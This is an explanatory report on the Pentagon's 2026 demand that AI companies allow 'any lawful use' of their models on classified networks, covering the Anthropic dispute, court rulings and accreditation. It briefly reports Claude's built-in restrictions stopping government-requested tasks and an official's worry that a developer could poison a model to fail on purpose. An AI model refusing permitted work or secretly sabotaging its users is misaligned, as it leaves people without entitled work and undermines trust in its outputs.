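# The Pentagon's push for AI models on classified networks without company usage restrictions

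## What did the Pentagon ask of AI companies in February 2026?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, was pressing leading US AI companies to supply their models for secret military work and to drop many of their usual rules on how the models can be used. The department has also been called the Department of War since President Donald Trump issued an executive order in September 2025, though formally changing its name would require Congress. It wanted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These models power chatbots and can turn large amounts of material into answers, summaries, computer code or plans.

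Four American companies were involved: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon picked all four in July 2025 to help it develop AI workflows for national security missions. The military had already begun using Claude in connection with various operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). So by February 2026 the companies had accepted military work in principle, but how secret that work could be and whose rules would govern it were still unsettled.

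### The Reuters report

The push became widely known on 11 February 2026, when Jeans and Seetharaman described it for Reuters. They wrote that at a White House event the day before, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told technology executives that the military aimed to have AI models on both its unclassified and classified networks.

Reuters got this account from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, not from Michael. The only direct quotation from the government's side came from an official who also asked for anonymity and said the Pentagon was "moving to deploy frontier AI capabilities across all classification levels." Neither remark mentions restrictions, but Reuters stated in its own voice that the Pentagon wanted the tools without many of the companies' standard limits. It attributed the reasoning to Pentagon officials in general, who had "bristled" at such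 limits and argued that complying with American law should be enough.

Only the companies commented on the record. OpenAI had reached a deal that week for unclassified use, and its spokesperson said going further would require a new or modified agreement. Anthropic's spokesperson said the government already used Claude extensively for national security missions and that talks about continuing that work were productive. Reuters could not determine how or when the Pentagon planned to put chatbots on classified networks.

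The claims became slightly stronger as other outlets picked up the story. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* listed all four companies as under pressure, while the opening of the Reuters report named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The word "unrestricted" in the headline also goes further than Reuters, which wrote of "many" restrictions and noted that some guardrails stayed in place even in OpenAI's unclassified deal.

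Later evidence supports the core of the report, including its most thinly sourced part. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael as saying on a podcast in March, while discussing the negotiations, that he wanted all of the companies on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later appeals court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed the department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, so the demand was already department policy when Michael addressed the executives.

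### What changes on a classified network

A classified network is a government computer network, separate from the public internet, that the government has approved for secret information. The military uses its unclassified networks mostly for administration and its classified ones for more sensitive work, which, as Jeans and Seetharaman noted, can include planning missions and targeting weapons. As in an office, an AI model can pull together more information there than staff have time to read. But an error that would only waste someone's time in a travel policy could kill people in a target file, as AI researchers were already warning when the Reuters report appeared.

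In February 2026, most of the tools that AI companies had built for the military ran only on unclassified networks. The main outlet was GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal that gave staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work and was open to more than 3 million people. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to loosen their usual rules for it, but Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT won approval for unclassified military work only at the end of August, after months of security testing. Anthropic's Claude was the exception, as the only one of the four companies' models available in classified settings. The military used it there through other companies' systems, and Anthropic's rules still bound the government.

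The Pentagon's request therefore meant different things for different companies. OpenAI, Google and xAI had relaxed their terms for office work and now had to decide whether to do something similar for classified work. Anthropic was already doing classified work, so for it the request meant giving up restrictions the military had been working under.

### Rules on paper and limits in the model

AI companies restrict the use of their models in two different ways, and much of the confusion about this dispute comes from treating them as the same.

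The first is the usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may not do with a company's model. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) traced the dispute to a clause that bars customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to the clause in the fall of 2025, when it approached Anthropic about bringing Claude to GenAI.mil, and asked the company to replace it with wording that permitted "all lawful uses."

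The second is the built-in safeguard. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests or add a filter that catches forbidden questions and answers. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling that came out of this dispute, gives examples from Claude. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, a set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy.

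Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven Smart System during the 2026 war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence and supports targeting. McNamee, relaying a Washington Post report, wrote that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, supplied real-time targeting and target prioritization in that campaign. In a hypothetical example of target prioritization, a planning officer on a classified network gives a model the intelligence reports on forty sites and asks it to rank them as targets for a strike that night.

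A usage policy does not itself prevent the model from answering the officer. Whether the request breaks a rule depends on the policy's wording, and the ranking looks permissible under Anthropic's two prohibitions because a person still decides what to hit. The policy would be breached if the officer instead linked the model to a weapon and left it to identify a target, judge that the conditions for attack were met and launch the strike. The appeals court described this as technically possible with Claude. The result would be a fully autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once switched on. The policy itself still would not stop the strike. Anthropic could protest or end the contract only if it found out, and a company has a limited view of what happens on a secret network. The D.C. Circuit recorded one dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions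 barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas.

A built-in safeguard, by contrast, takes effect immediately, whatever the contract allows. A model trained to avoid contributing to deaths might refuse to rank the forty sites even though the usage policy permits it, leaving the officer without a ranking hours before the strike. The Pentagon had some grounds for worrying about this. The court found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. Michael went much further in his podcast appearance. Fortune reported his concern that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military on purpose, a risk that was hypothetical, unlike the refusals.

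### What "any lawful use" means

"Any lawful use," which officials also phrased as "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes," is a contract term that lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits. It removes the company's own list of forbidden uses but does not legalize anything that was illegal before.

In the example, the contract would no longer distinguish between ranking the forty sites for an officer and letting the model strike them alone. Either use would be allowed if it was lawful, and the Pentagon would initially decide whether it was. Signing the contract would not retrain the model, so if Claude refused to rank targets before, it would still refuse afterward unless Anthropic changed the model or supplied a different version.

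Accounts differ on whether the term obliges a company to do that. 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, described the term as barring companies from adding their own ethical or technical limits, which would cover the safeguards as well as the policy. OpenAI's deal for GenAI.mil was less strict, since it left some guardrails in place. The contracts themselves have to settle the question, and the term may not have the same effect in each.

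None of these arrangements makes the ranking more accurate. A model can hallucinate, or produce a false statement that seems as plausible as a true one, without violating the usage policy, breaking the law or triggering a filter.

### The two positions

The Pentagon held that it should be free to use commercial AI for anything American law allows, and that the military and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. A senior administration official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that Anthropic's forbidden categories contained so much gray area that negotiating individual uses, or having Claude unexpectedly block some of them, was unworkable.

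Anthropic was willing to do much military work but did not allow two uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to 吳, its reasons were that current frontier models are too unreliable to fire weapons without endangering American troops and civilians, and that mass surveillance could violate citizens' rights.

The official's complaint about predictability is hard to dismiss, because someone planning an operation needs to know beforehand what a tool will and won't do, not find out when it refuses midway. The Pentagon's case is weaker where it assumes that existing law sets adequate limits. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) gave the counterargument that existing surveillance law does not account for AI. The Pentagon can already collect large amounts of information about people, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. A person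 can get through only so many of these records, but a model could assemble them into profiles of a great many civilians, and each step might be lawful. A promise to obey the law adds little protection against that use, and Anthropic's clause would have added some. Still, it is fair to object that Anthropic was not elected to fill gaps in the law.

The other three companies did not publicly join this argument when the Reuters report appeared. OpenAI said classified use would need a separate agreement but did not specify the terms.

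### Main dates

About fifteen months separated the first contracts with all four companies from the Pentagon's abandonment of Claude.

- July 2025: The Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for AI work on national security missions.
- Fall 2025: The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil.
- January 2026: Hegseth directed that "any lawful use" language go into the department's AI contracts.
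- 10 February 2026: Michael told executives that the military wanted their models on classified networks too, and Reuters reported it the next day.
- 26 and 27 February 2026: Anthropic refused the term, and a day later, as 吳 recounted, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of covered contracts; an order to remove it within 180 days followed on 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny.
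- 26 March and 8 April 2026: Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, then the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation before it, events covered in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon signed classified-network agreements with seven companies, among them OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, as DW reported.
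- 27 August 2026: Lin overturned the Pentagon's ban, calling it "illegal and baseless," in the words SiliconANGLE quoted.
- 31 August 2026: ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.
- 25 September 2026: The D.C. Circuit, ruling 2-1 under a procurement security law of 2018, upheld the exclusion of Claude.
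- 5 October 2026: The BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, about two months later than planned, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, a request still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably agree.

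## Where did the demand for "any lawful use" come from?

Six years before the Pentagon told AI companies to drop their rules, it wrote some of its own. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, which an advisory panel called the Defense Innovation Board had spent 15 months developing. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, they apply in combat as well as outside it:

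- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how a system works and how its makers developed it.
- Reliable: each system has "explicit, well-defined uses," and the Pentagon tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

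The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then coordinated this work, wrote in *A Closer Look* that the principles were meant to uphold "legal, ethical and policy commitments." The Pentagon had therefore committed itself to more than obeying the law. But the principles gave suppliers no say over how the Pentagon used their products, so a contract allowing any lawful use does not breach the principles. Such a contract does make the reliability principle harder to satisfy, because "anything lawful" is not a well-defined use that someone can test. Before an officer could rely on a model to rank sites for a strike, the Pentagon would have to define target ranking as a use and test the model on it.

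### The companies' own bans

Google had already set its own limits by then. In September 2017 it took a contract to identify objects in drone footage under Project Maven, the Pentagon program that the Maven Smart System is named after. Thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018 to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). That June the company published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons, other technologies mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms."

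Google's restrictions still allowed military customers. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018), then head of the cloud business, wrote that Google would honor its existing Maven contract but not seek another, and would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and healthcare.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's written usage policy was broader, prohibiting both "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The company then rewrote the page and dropped the military ban without announcing it, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed. The new version still prohibited users from harming others and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted clearer rules and the ability to pursue some national security work,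 such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's old policy had plainly disallowed military work, while the new one emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law." She pointed out that much weapons development and warfare is lawful, so a standard based on legality would permit many uses the old one had forbidden. The Pentagon's critics would make much the same argument two years later. In 2024, however, OpenAI's remaining weapons rule prohibited some uses that the law allowed.

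Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue on 4 February 2025, two weeks into Donald Trump's second term, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, Google explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security." It said it would still respect international law and human rights and would weigh each project's benefits against its risks. The 2018 principles had included a similar test, but they had also ruled out the listed applications regardless of their benefits.

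Two of the four companies had relaxed their rules well before the Pentagon made that a condition of doing business. They had commercial reasons, since a ban on military work kept them from winning military contracts.

### The 2025 prototype agreements

Those budgets opened up in the summer of 2025. OpenAI received the first of four agreements in June, a month before the other companies, though all four are often dated to July. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million agreement with OpenAI to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains," where "enterprise" means the Pentagon's internal business. The award was an "other transaction agreement," which the military can use for prototypes without following many of its ordinary purchasing rules.

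Anthropic, Google and xAI followed on 14 July. That day's announcement, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), also named OpenAI, which probably explains the confusion over dates. It came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which manages the Pentagon's adoption of AI and capped each agreement at $200 million.

For companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic, the agreements mattered more as a way into military work than as income. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1 percent of the agreement's maximum value. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists the same amount for Anthropic. When the Pentagon later extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, the potential value listed on HigherGov rose by one dollar.

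The CDAO said the money would go toward "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own instead of answering one question at a time. In Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), a CDAO official compared the agents to virtual personal assistants that could take over mundane tasks.

The contract documents show a wider ambition. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted, through a freedom of information lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The possible applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting.

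The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon. The Pentagon could share test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and send engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises, where participants talk through simulated crises. They would also forecast the risks of coming models to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise." Google was to brief officials on how adversaries used AI and lead several seminars on "responsible AI." Six months later, Hegseth put that phrase in quotation marks.

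Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that companies forecasting the dangers of their own products have a conflict of interest. That complaint is fair, even though the companies have inside knowledge of their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, noted that the contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems," which she said cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later claimed to have set. But an autonomous system can be a cargo drone or a program that patrols a network for intruders, so the phrase does not prove that either company agreed to build autonomous weapons. The redactions make it hard to know what the prototypes did.

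None of these agreements appears to have required the companies to give up their usage policies. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its announcement that "all use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines." An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that those policies prohibited using its technology to develop or use weapons. These are the company's descriptions, not contract language, and they are in some tension with the Pentagon's use of the word "warfighting." OpenAI's own examples were further from combat: health care for military families, procurement data and cyber defense. Still, OpenAI said publicly that its rules governed a Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon went ahead with the deal.

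### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth set out a different approach in the six-page AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. Most of it is about speed. He wanted an "AI-first" military and ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to create it. One would use AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, was to offer leading models "at all classification levels," not just for unclassified work.

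Hegseth also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as people intend.

The demand for "any lawful use" comes near the end, in a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." A single paragraph there makes two different complaints. Hegseth began with diversity programs and "social ideology," and said the Pentagon must not use models whose ideological "tuning" gets in the way of truthful answers. He then turned to the companies' rules, and wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

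Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing, 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured." The wording covers more than contracts with AI companies. Claude, for example, reached the military through other companies' systems, so those companies' contracts could fall under the order too. Hegseth made no exception for especially dangerous uses. He did not supply the text of the clause or say who would settle disagreements about whether a use was lawful.

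He was less clear about what he meant by utopian idealism. He did not name or withdraw the 2020 principles. But he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, and he listed testing and evaluation, which the reliability principle depends on, among the areas where officials had to remove "blockers." The principles arguably survived intact, but an official ordered to field a new model within 30 days would have less time to apply them.

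The order on usage policies covered only contractual rules and did not require companies to stop their models from refusing requests. A draft for OpenAI's contract did include a requirement for "minimal refusal rates," but OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that it had rejected that language.

### What the memorandum changed

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for some time. Judge Lin described this history, which the two sides largely did not dispute, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was already looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always included the two prohibitions Anthropic later refused to drop.

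Those two prohibitions were in place when the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top secret work, after 18 months of vetting, and when it then gave the company one of the July 2025 agreements. Lin found that the Pentagon had not regarded the restrictions as a national security risk before the dispute.

The Pentagon's position changed with the GenAI.mil talks in the fall of 2025, when it asked for "all lawful uses" of Claude for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors. Hegseth's memorandum later turned this request to one company, for one platform, into a standard term for every purchase of AI services. Companies had been able to treat their usage policies as part of what they were selling, but the memorandum made those policies a reason for the Pentagon not to buy.

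The change was not absolute in practice. OpenAI signed a classified agreement seven weeks after the memorandum and says the agreement still rules out certain uses. The order to include standard language did not settle what else a contract could contain.

### Michael's account of dependence on one supplier

On a podcast on 6 March 2026, Emil Michael gave his explanation for why the issue became urgent. Hegseth had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk three days earlier, so Michael was also defending a decision that Anthropic was contesting. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) relates his account, which starts with the US raid in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro in early January. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their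 access.

Michael said he began to wonder what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next such operation and left American forces at risk. He took the problem to Hegseth. Michael said that discovering how heavily they depended on one supplier, with no alternative, was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon." He acknowledged that Anthropic's competitors had contributed to this by being slower to send engineers to work alongside customers, while Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department.

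The dependence he described was real, but the Pentagon had made its demand to Anthropic months before the raid, so the raid cannot explain where the demand came from. The memorandum was probably also under way before the raid, because it came out within days of it and the file numbers stamped on its first page end in "25."

An "any lawful use" term also only partly addresses Michael's fear. It would help if a supplier tried to end the contract because it objected to an operation, since the supplier would have given up that ground for complaint. But the term wouldn't prevent outages or refusals, and a second model that can take over is better protection against those. Hegseth had ordered something close to that elsewhere in the memorandum, telling program managers to buy systems whose parts another company could replace without the original contractor's help.

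## Which models were on which military networks in February 2026?

In mid-February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model that the military clearly relied on for classified work. Google's Gemini was running on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal, and OpenAI and xAI had agreed to put ChatGPT and Grok there. A company needs several separate permissions before an officer can enter secret information into its model, and Anthropic's lead came mostly from approvals and partnerships it had started collecting in 2023.

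### How a commercial model gets onto a military network

The process starts with FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which sets common security checks for cloud services that federal agencies use. An accredited outside assessor tests the service against a list of controls, and the "High" list is stricter than the "Moderate" one.

The Pentagon then adds requirements of its own, depending on how sensitive the data is. It grades that sensitivity in Impact Levels. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the rulebook of the Defense Information Systems Agency, has four of them, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6:

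- Level 2 covers information cleared for public release and other unclassified information of low sensitivity.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which agencies must protect under a law or government policy.
- Level 5 covers controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to secret.

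Top secret work is off this scale and needs separate approval.

For levels 4 and above, a part of the Pentagon has to sponsor the service. If the assessor's report satisfies DISA, the agency grants a provisional authorization. The official responsible for a particular military system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk of using the service there, and if so grants an "authority to operate." DISA authorizes a specific service, not the company that sells it. An AI service that runs on another company's cloud inherits that cloud's protections, but DISA still has to assess the service itself.

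Level 6 is a big jump because the supplier has to run the service on infrastructure separate from everything else it operates. Users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, or another approved circuit. Only a supplier with a federal contract can offer such a service. DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product, but an AI company must build a closed cloud to run it or use someone else's, which is a good reason to work with Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

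A supplier that handles classified information also needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and its staff need personal clearances. These clearances cover the company and its people but not its model, so a company can hold a top secret clearance while its product is approved only for unclassified data.

DISA's checks cover leaks, tampering and outages. They help keep the officer's list of forty sites secret but do not test whether the model ranks the sites well.

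### Who can update the model and see how it is used

After the approvals, the AI company hands over a copy of its model, which is mostly a very large file of numbers set during training, plus software that uses those numbers to produce answers. On a classified network, the copy runs on servers inside the closed cloud, and the military usually reaches it through another contractor's program. When the officer asks for the ranking, that program sends the request to the copy and receives the answer without using the AI company's own servers.

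Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Claude is deployed and updated on military networks. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a copy of the model after the military deploys it, and the copy does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and supply it as a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

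Anthropic also cannot read the military's prompts. Claude Gov has a limited monitoring tool, but Anthropic does not receive its scores. That leaves the military, and perhaps the contractor whose platform it uses, to check how it uses Claude.

The Pentagon disputed parts of this account during the litigation. In a March memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior mid-operation. He later listed ways the company could affect a model before and after delivery. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) tried to rebut them. Michael was right about the period before delivery, since Anthropic trains the model and accepts that it can influence it then. His case was much weaker for the period afterward. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch, and that its cleared engineers could work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gave them access.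 By August the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access, and Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

Keeping the model in a closed cloud also makes it hard for the Pentagon to meet Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models. The military's copy falls behind as the public version is updated, and each replacement needs another round of testing.

### Claude's route onto classified networks

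Anthropic began building the infrastructure and seeking the approvals for government work in 2023, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024.

The most important step came in November 2024, when Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to defense and intelligence customers within Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* reports that Claude could work at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to secret. Anthropic put Claude into software the military already used, so it did not have to build a cloud for secret data or persuade the military to adopt a new program.

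In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions that Anthropic had developed with feedback from national security agencies. It again used them through partners' platforms. These versions were better at analyzing cybersecurity data and at languages important to the agencies, and they were less likely to refuse military tasks. Ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material, which would make it nearly useless on a classified network.

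Claude received its own approval for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, about seven months after it became available for secret work through Palantir's platform. This order was probably possible because DISA authorizes each service separately. The June approval allowed unclassified work under Claude's own authorization.

After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance that allowed the company itself to support classified projects. Claude did not reach classified networks through the July 2025 prototype agreement, which came later.

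Anthropic said Claude was used on these systems to process complex data, spot trends, review documents and help officials make urgent decisions. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the Maduro raid.

### The four companies in mid-February 2026

The table shows which models were on which networks around 15 February, a few days after OpenAI's deal for GenAI.mil and about a week before news of xAI's classified agreement.

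| Company and model | Unclassified access | Classified access | Route | Restrictions in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Agreed for GenAI.mil but not yet live there; other OpenAI models available through Microsoft | No agreement for ChatGPT; OpenAI models authorized in Microsoft's secret and top secret clouds | GenAI.mil; Microsoft's Azure cloud | "All lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, with ChatGPT's standard built-in safeguards; Microsoft's terms on Azure |
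| Anthropic (Claude) | Approved at levels 4 and 5; not on GenAI.mil | In use | Contractors' platforms, including Palantir's on Amazon's cloud | Anthropic's usage policy, including its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons |
| Google (Gemini) | Live on GenAI.mil since December 2025 | No agreement; talks under way | Google's own cloud | "All lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, with some built-in safeguards removed |
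| xAI (Grok) | Agreed for GenAI.mil but not yet live there | None until an agreement reported on 23 February | GenAI.mil | "All lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, with some built-in safeguards removed |

Reports about xAI differ mainly because of their dates. On 11 February, Jeans and Seetharaman wrote that Anthropic was the only AI company available in classified settings. On 23 February, Axios reported that xAI had signed an agreement to allow Grok on classified systems, which a defense official confirmed. Axios added that Claude had been the only model available there until then. Both reports support the entry in the table.

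The xAI contract does not show that Grok was already installed, and Axios said it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude or how long that would take. On 9 March, Anthropic still described Claude as the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. But Anthropic based that claim on a New York Times article from 18 February, before the xAI deal became public, so it does not show whether Grok was running by March.

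The column on unclassified access has the same problem. Axios listed Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok as available on the military's unclassified systems. Gemini was available; Google Cloud (2025) announced in December that Gemini would be the first model on GenAI.mil, with approval at Impact Level 5. But ChatGPT and Grok did not appear on the portal until 31 August 2026, so "available" overstated what staff could use, at least on GenAI.mil.

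The entries on restrictions for OpenAI, Google and xAI come mostly from *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). All three companies accepted the "all lawful uses" clause for GenAI.mil. Google and xAI also removed some restrictions from the models themselves, while OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT the public gets.

### Why the military relied on Claude

Besides Claude, OpenAI's models also had approval for classified data. Microsoft sells them to the government through a service called Azure OpenAI. Microsoft said in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) that DISA had authorized the service at Impact Level 6 in February 2025, a year before the Reuters report. The service was also approved for Microsoft's top secret cloud early that year. DefenseScoop named GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT,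 as one that agencies could use there.

Microsoft named Palantir as an early adopter of the service in both its secret and top secret clouds, so the approvals had led to some use. How much military work the OpenAI models did there is unclear. The statement that only Anthropic was "available" in classified settings is too strong if it includes models sold through Microsoft. It is more accurate as a description of which frontier model the military depended on. Albergotti's narrower point, that ChatGPT lacked clearance for top secret work, can also be true, because ChatGPT and Azure OpenAI are different products with separate approvals.

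Buying a model through a contractor could free the Pentagon from the AI company's rules. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models Despite Ban*, the government could buy Azure OpenAI under Microsoft's terms of service starting in 2023. OpenAI's own policy still banned military use at the time. With Claude, however, the Pentagon remained bound by Anthropic's rules even when it went through a contractor.

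Google was still negotiating classified use of Gemini in 2026, even though it already had a suitable cloud. Its closed version of Google Cloud won approval at Impact Level 6 in May 2025, and Palmer (2025), a Google executive, wrote that it already had top secret accreditation. Google Cloud also advertised that customers could use Gemini there alongside secret data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*, the talks included adding racks of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and installing Google's own AI chips in a classified environment for the first time. Besides approval, a cloud needs enough hardware to run the model, and the company and the Pentagon have to agree on what the military may do with it.

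For OpenAI, the terms were probably the larger obstacle. On 23 February, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal," although the Pentagon had revived the talks with new urgency. By the end of the month they had a deal, which OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes. They could not have built and accredited a secret cloud in that time, but they could settle the wording of a contract, and the Pentagon had a strong reason to hurry as its relationship with Anthropic broke down.

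Anthropic had completed these stages earlier, with a partner already established in the military, which fits Michael's complaint about its slower competitors. So the Pentagon depended on Claude partly because Anthropic had done the work first, not just because of how good the model was.

### Why Anthropic's rules still bound the government

The contractors that supplied Claude to the military had agreed to a version of Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work, according to Lin. This version was looser than the policy for ordinary customers but kept the two prohibitions.

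Hegseth's memorandum did not cancel those terms. Its deadline for new contract language was months away, and in February the contracts covering Claude still contained the old terms. The Pentagon had won the broadest permission on GenAI.mil, where staff did unclassified work, while Anthropic's restrictions still applied on the networks it used for military operations.

Michael wanted those restrictions removed, but in his March memorandum he relied on them to defend the military's use of Claude. He complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation, and argued that the use was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in the existing contract with the Pentagon's main contractor.

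## What did OpenAI agree to for GenAI.mil?

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for unclassified work and to let the Pentagon use it there for any lawful purpose. OpenAI dropped its own list of forbidden uses for the portal but apparently kept the refusals trained into the model.

### The portal

GenAI.mil opened to the Pentagon's military personnel, civilian employees and contractors on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, as the Department of War announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Staff can chat with a model, upload documents and get answers drawn from them, and run longer research tasks, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*. They may not enter health records, personally identifiable information or anything classified.

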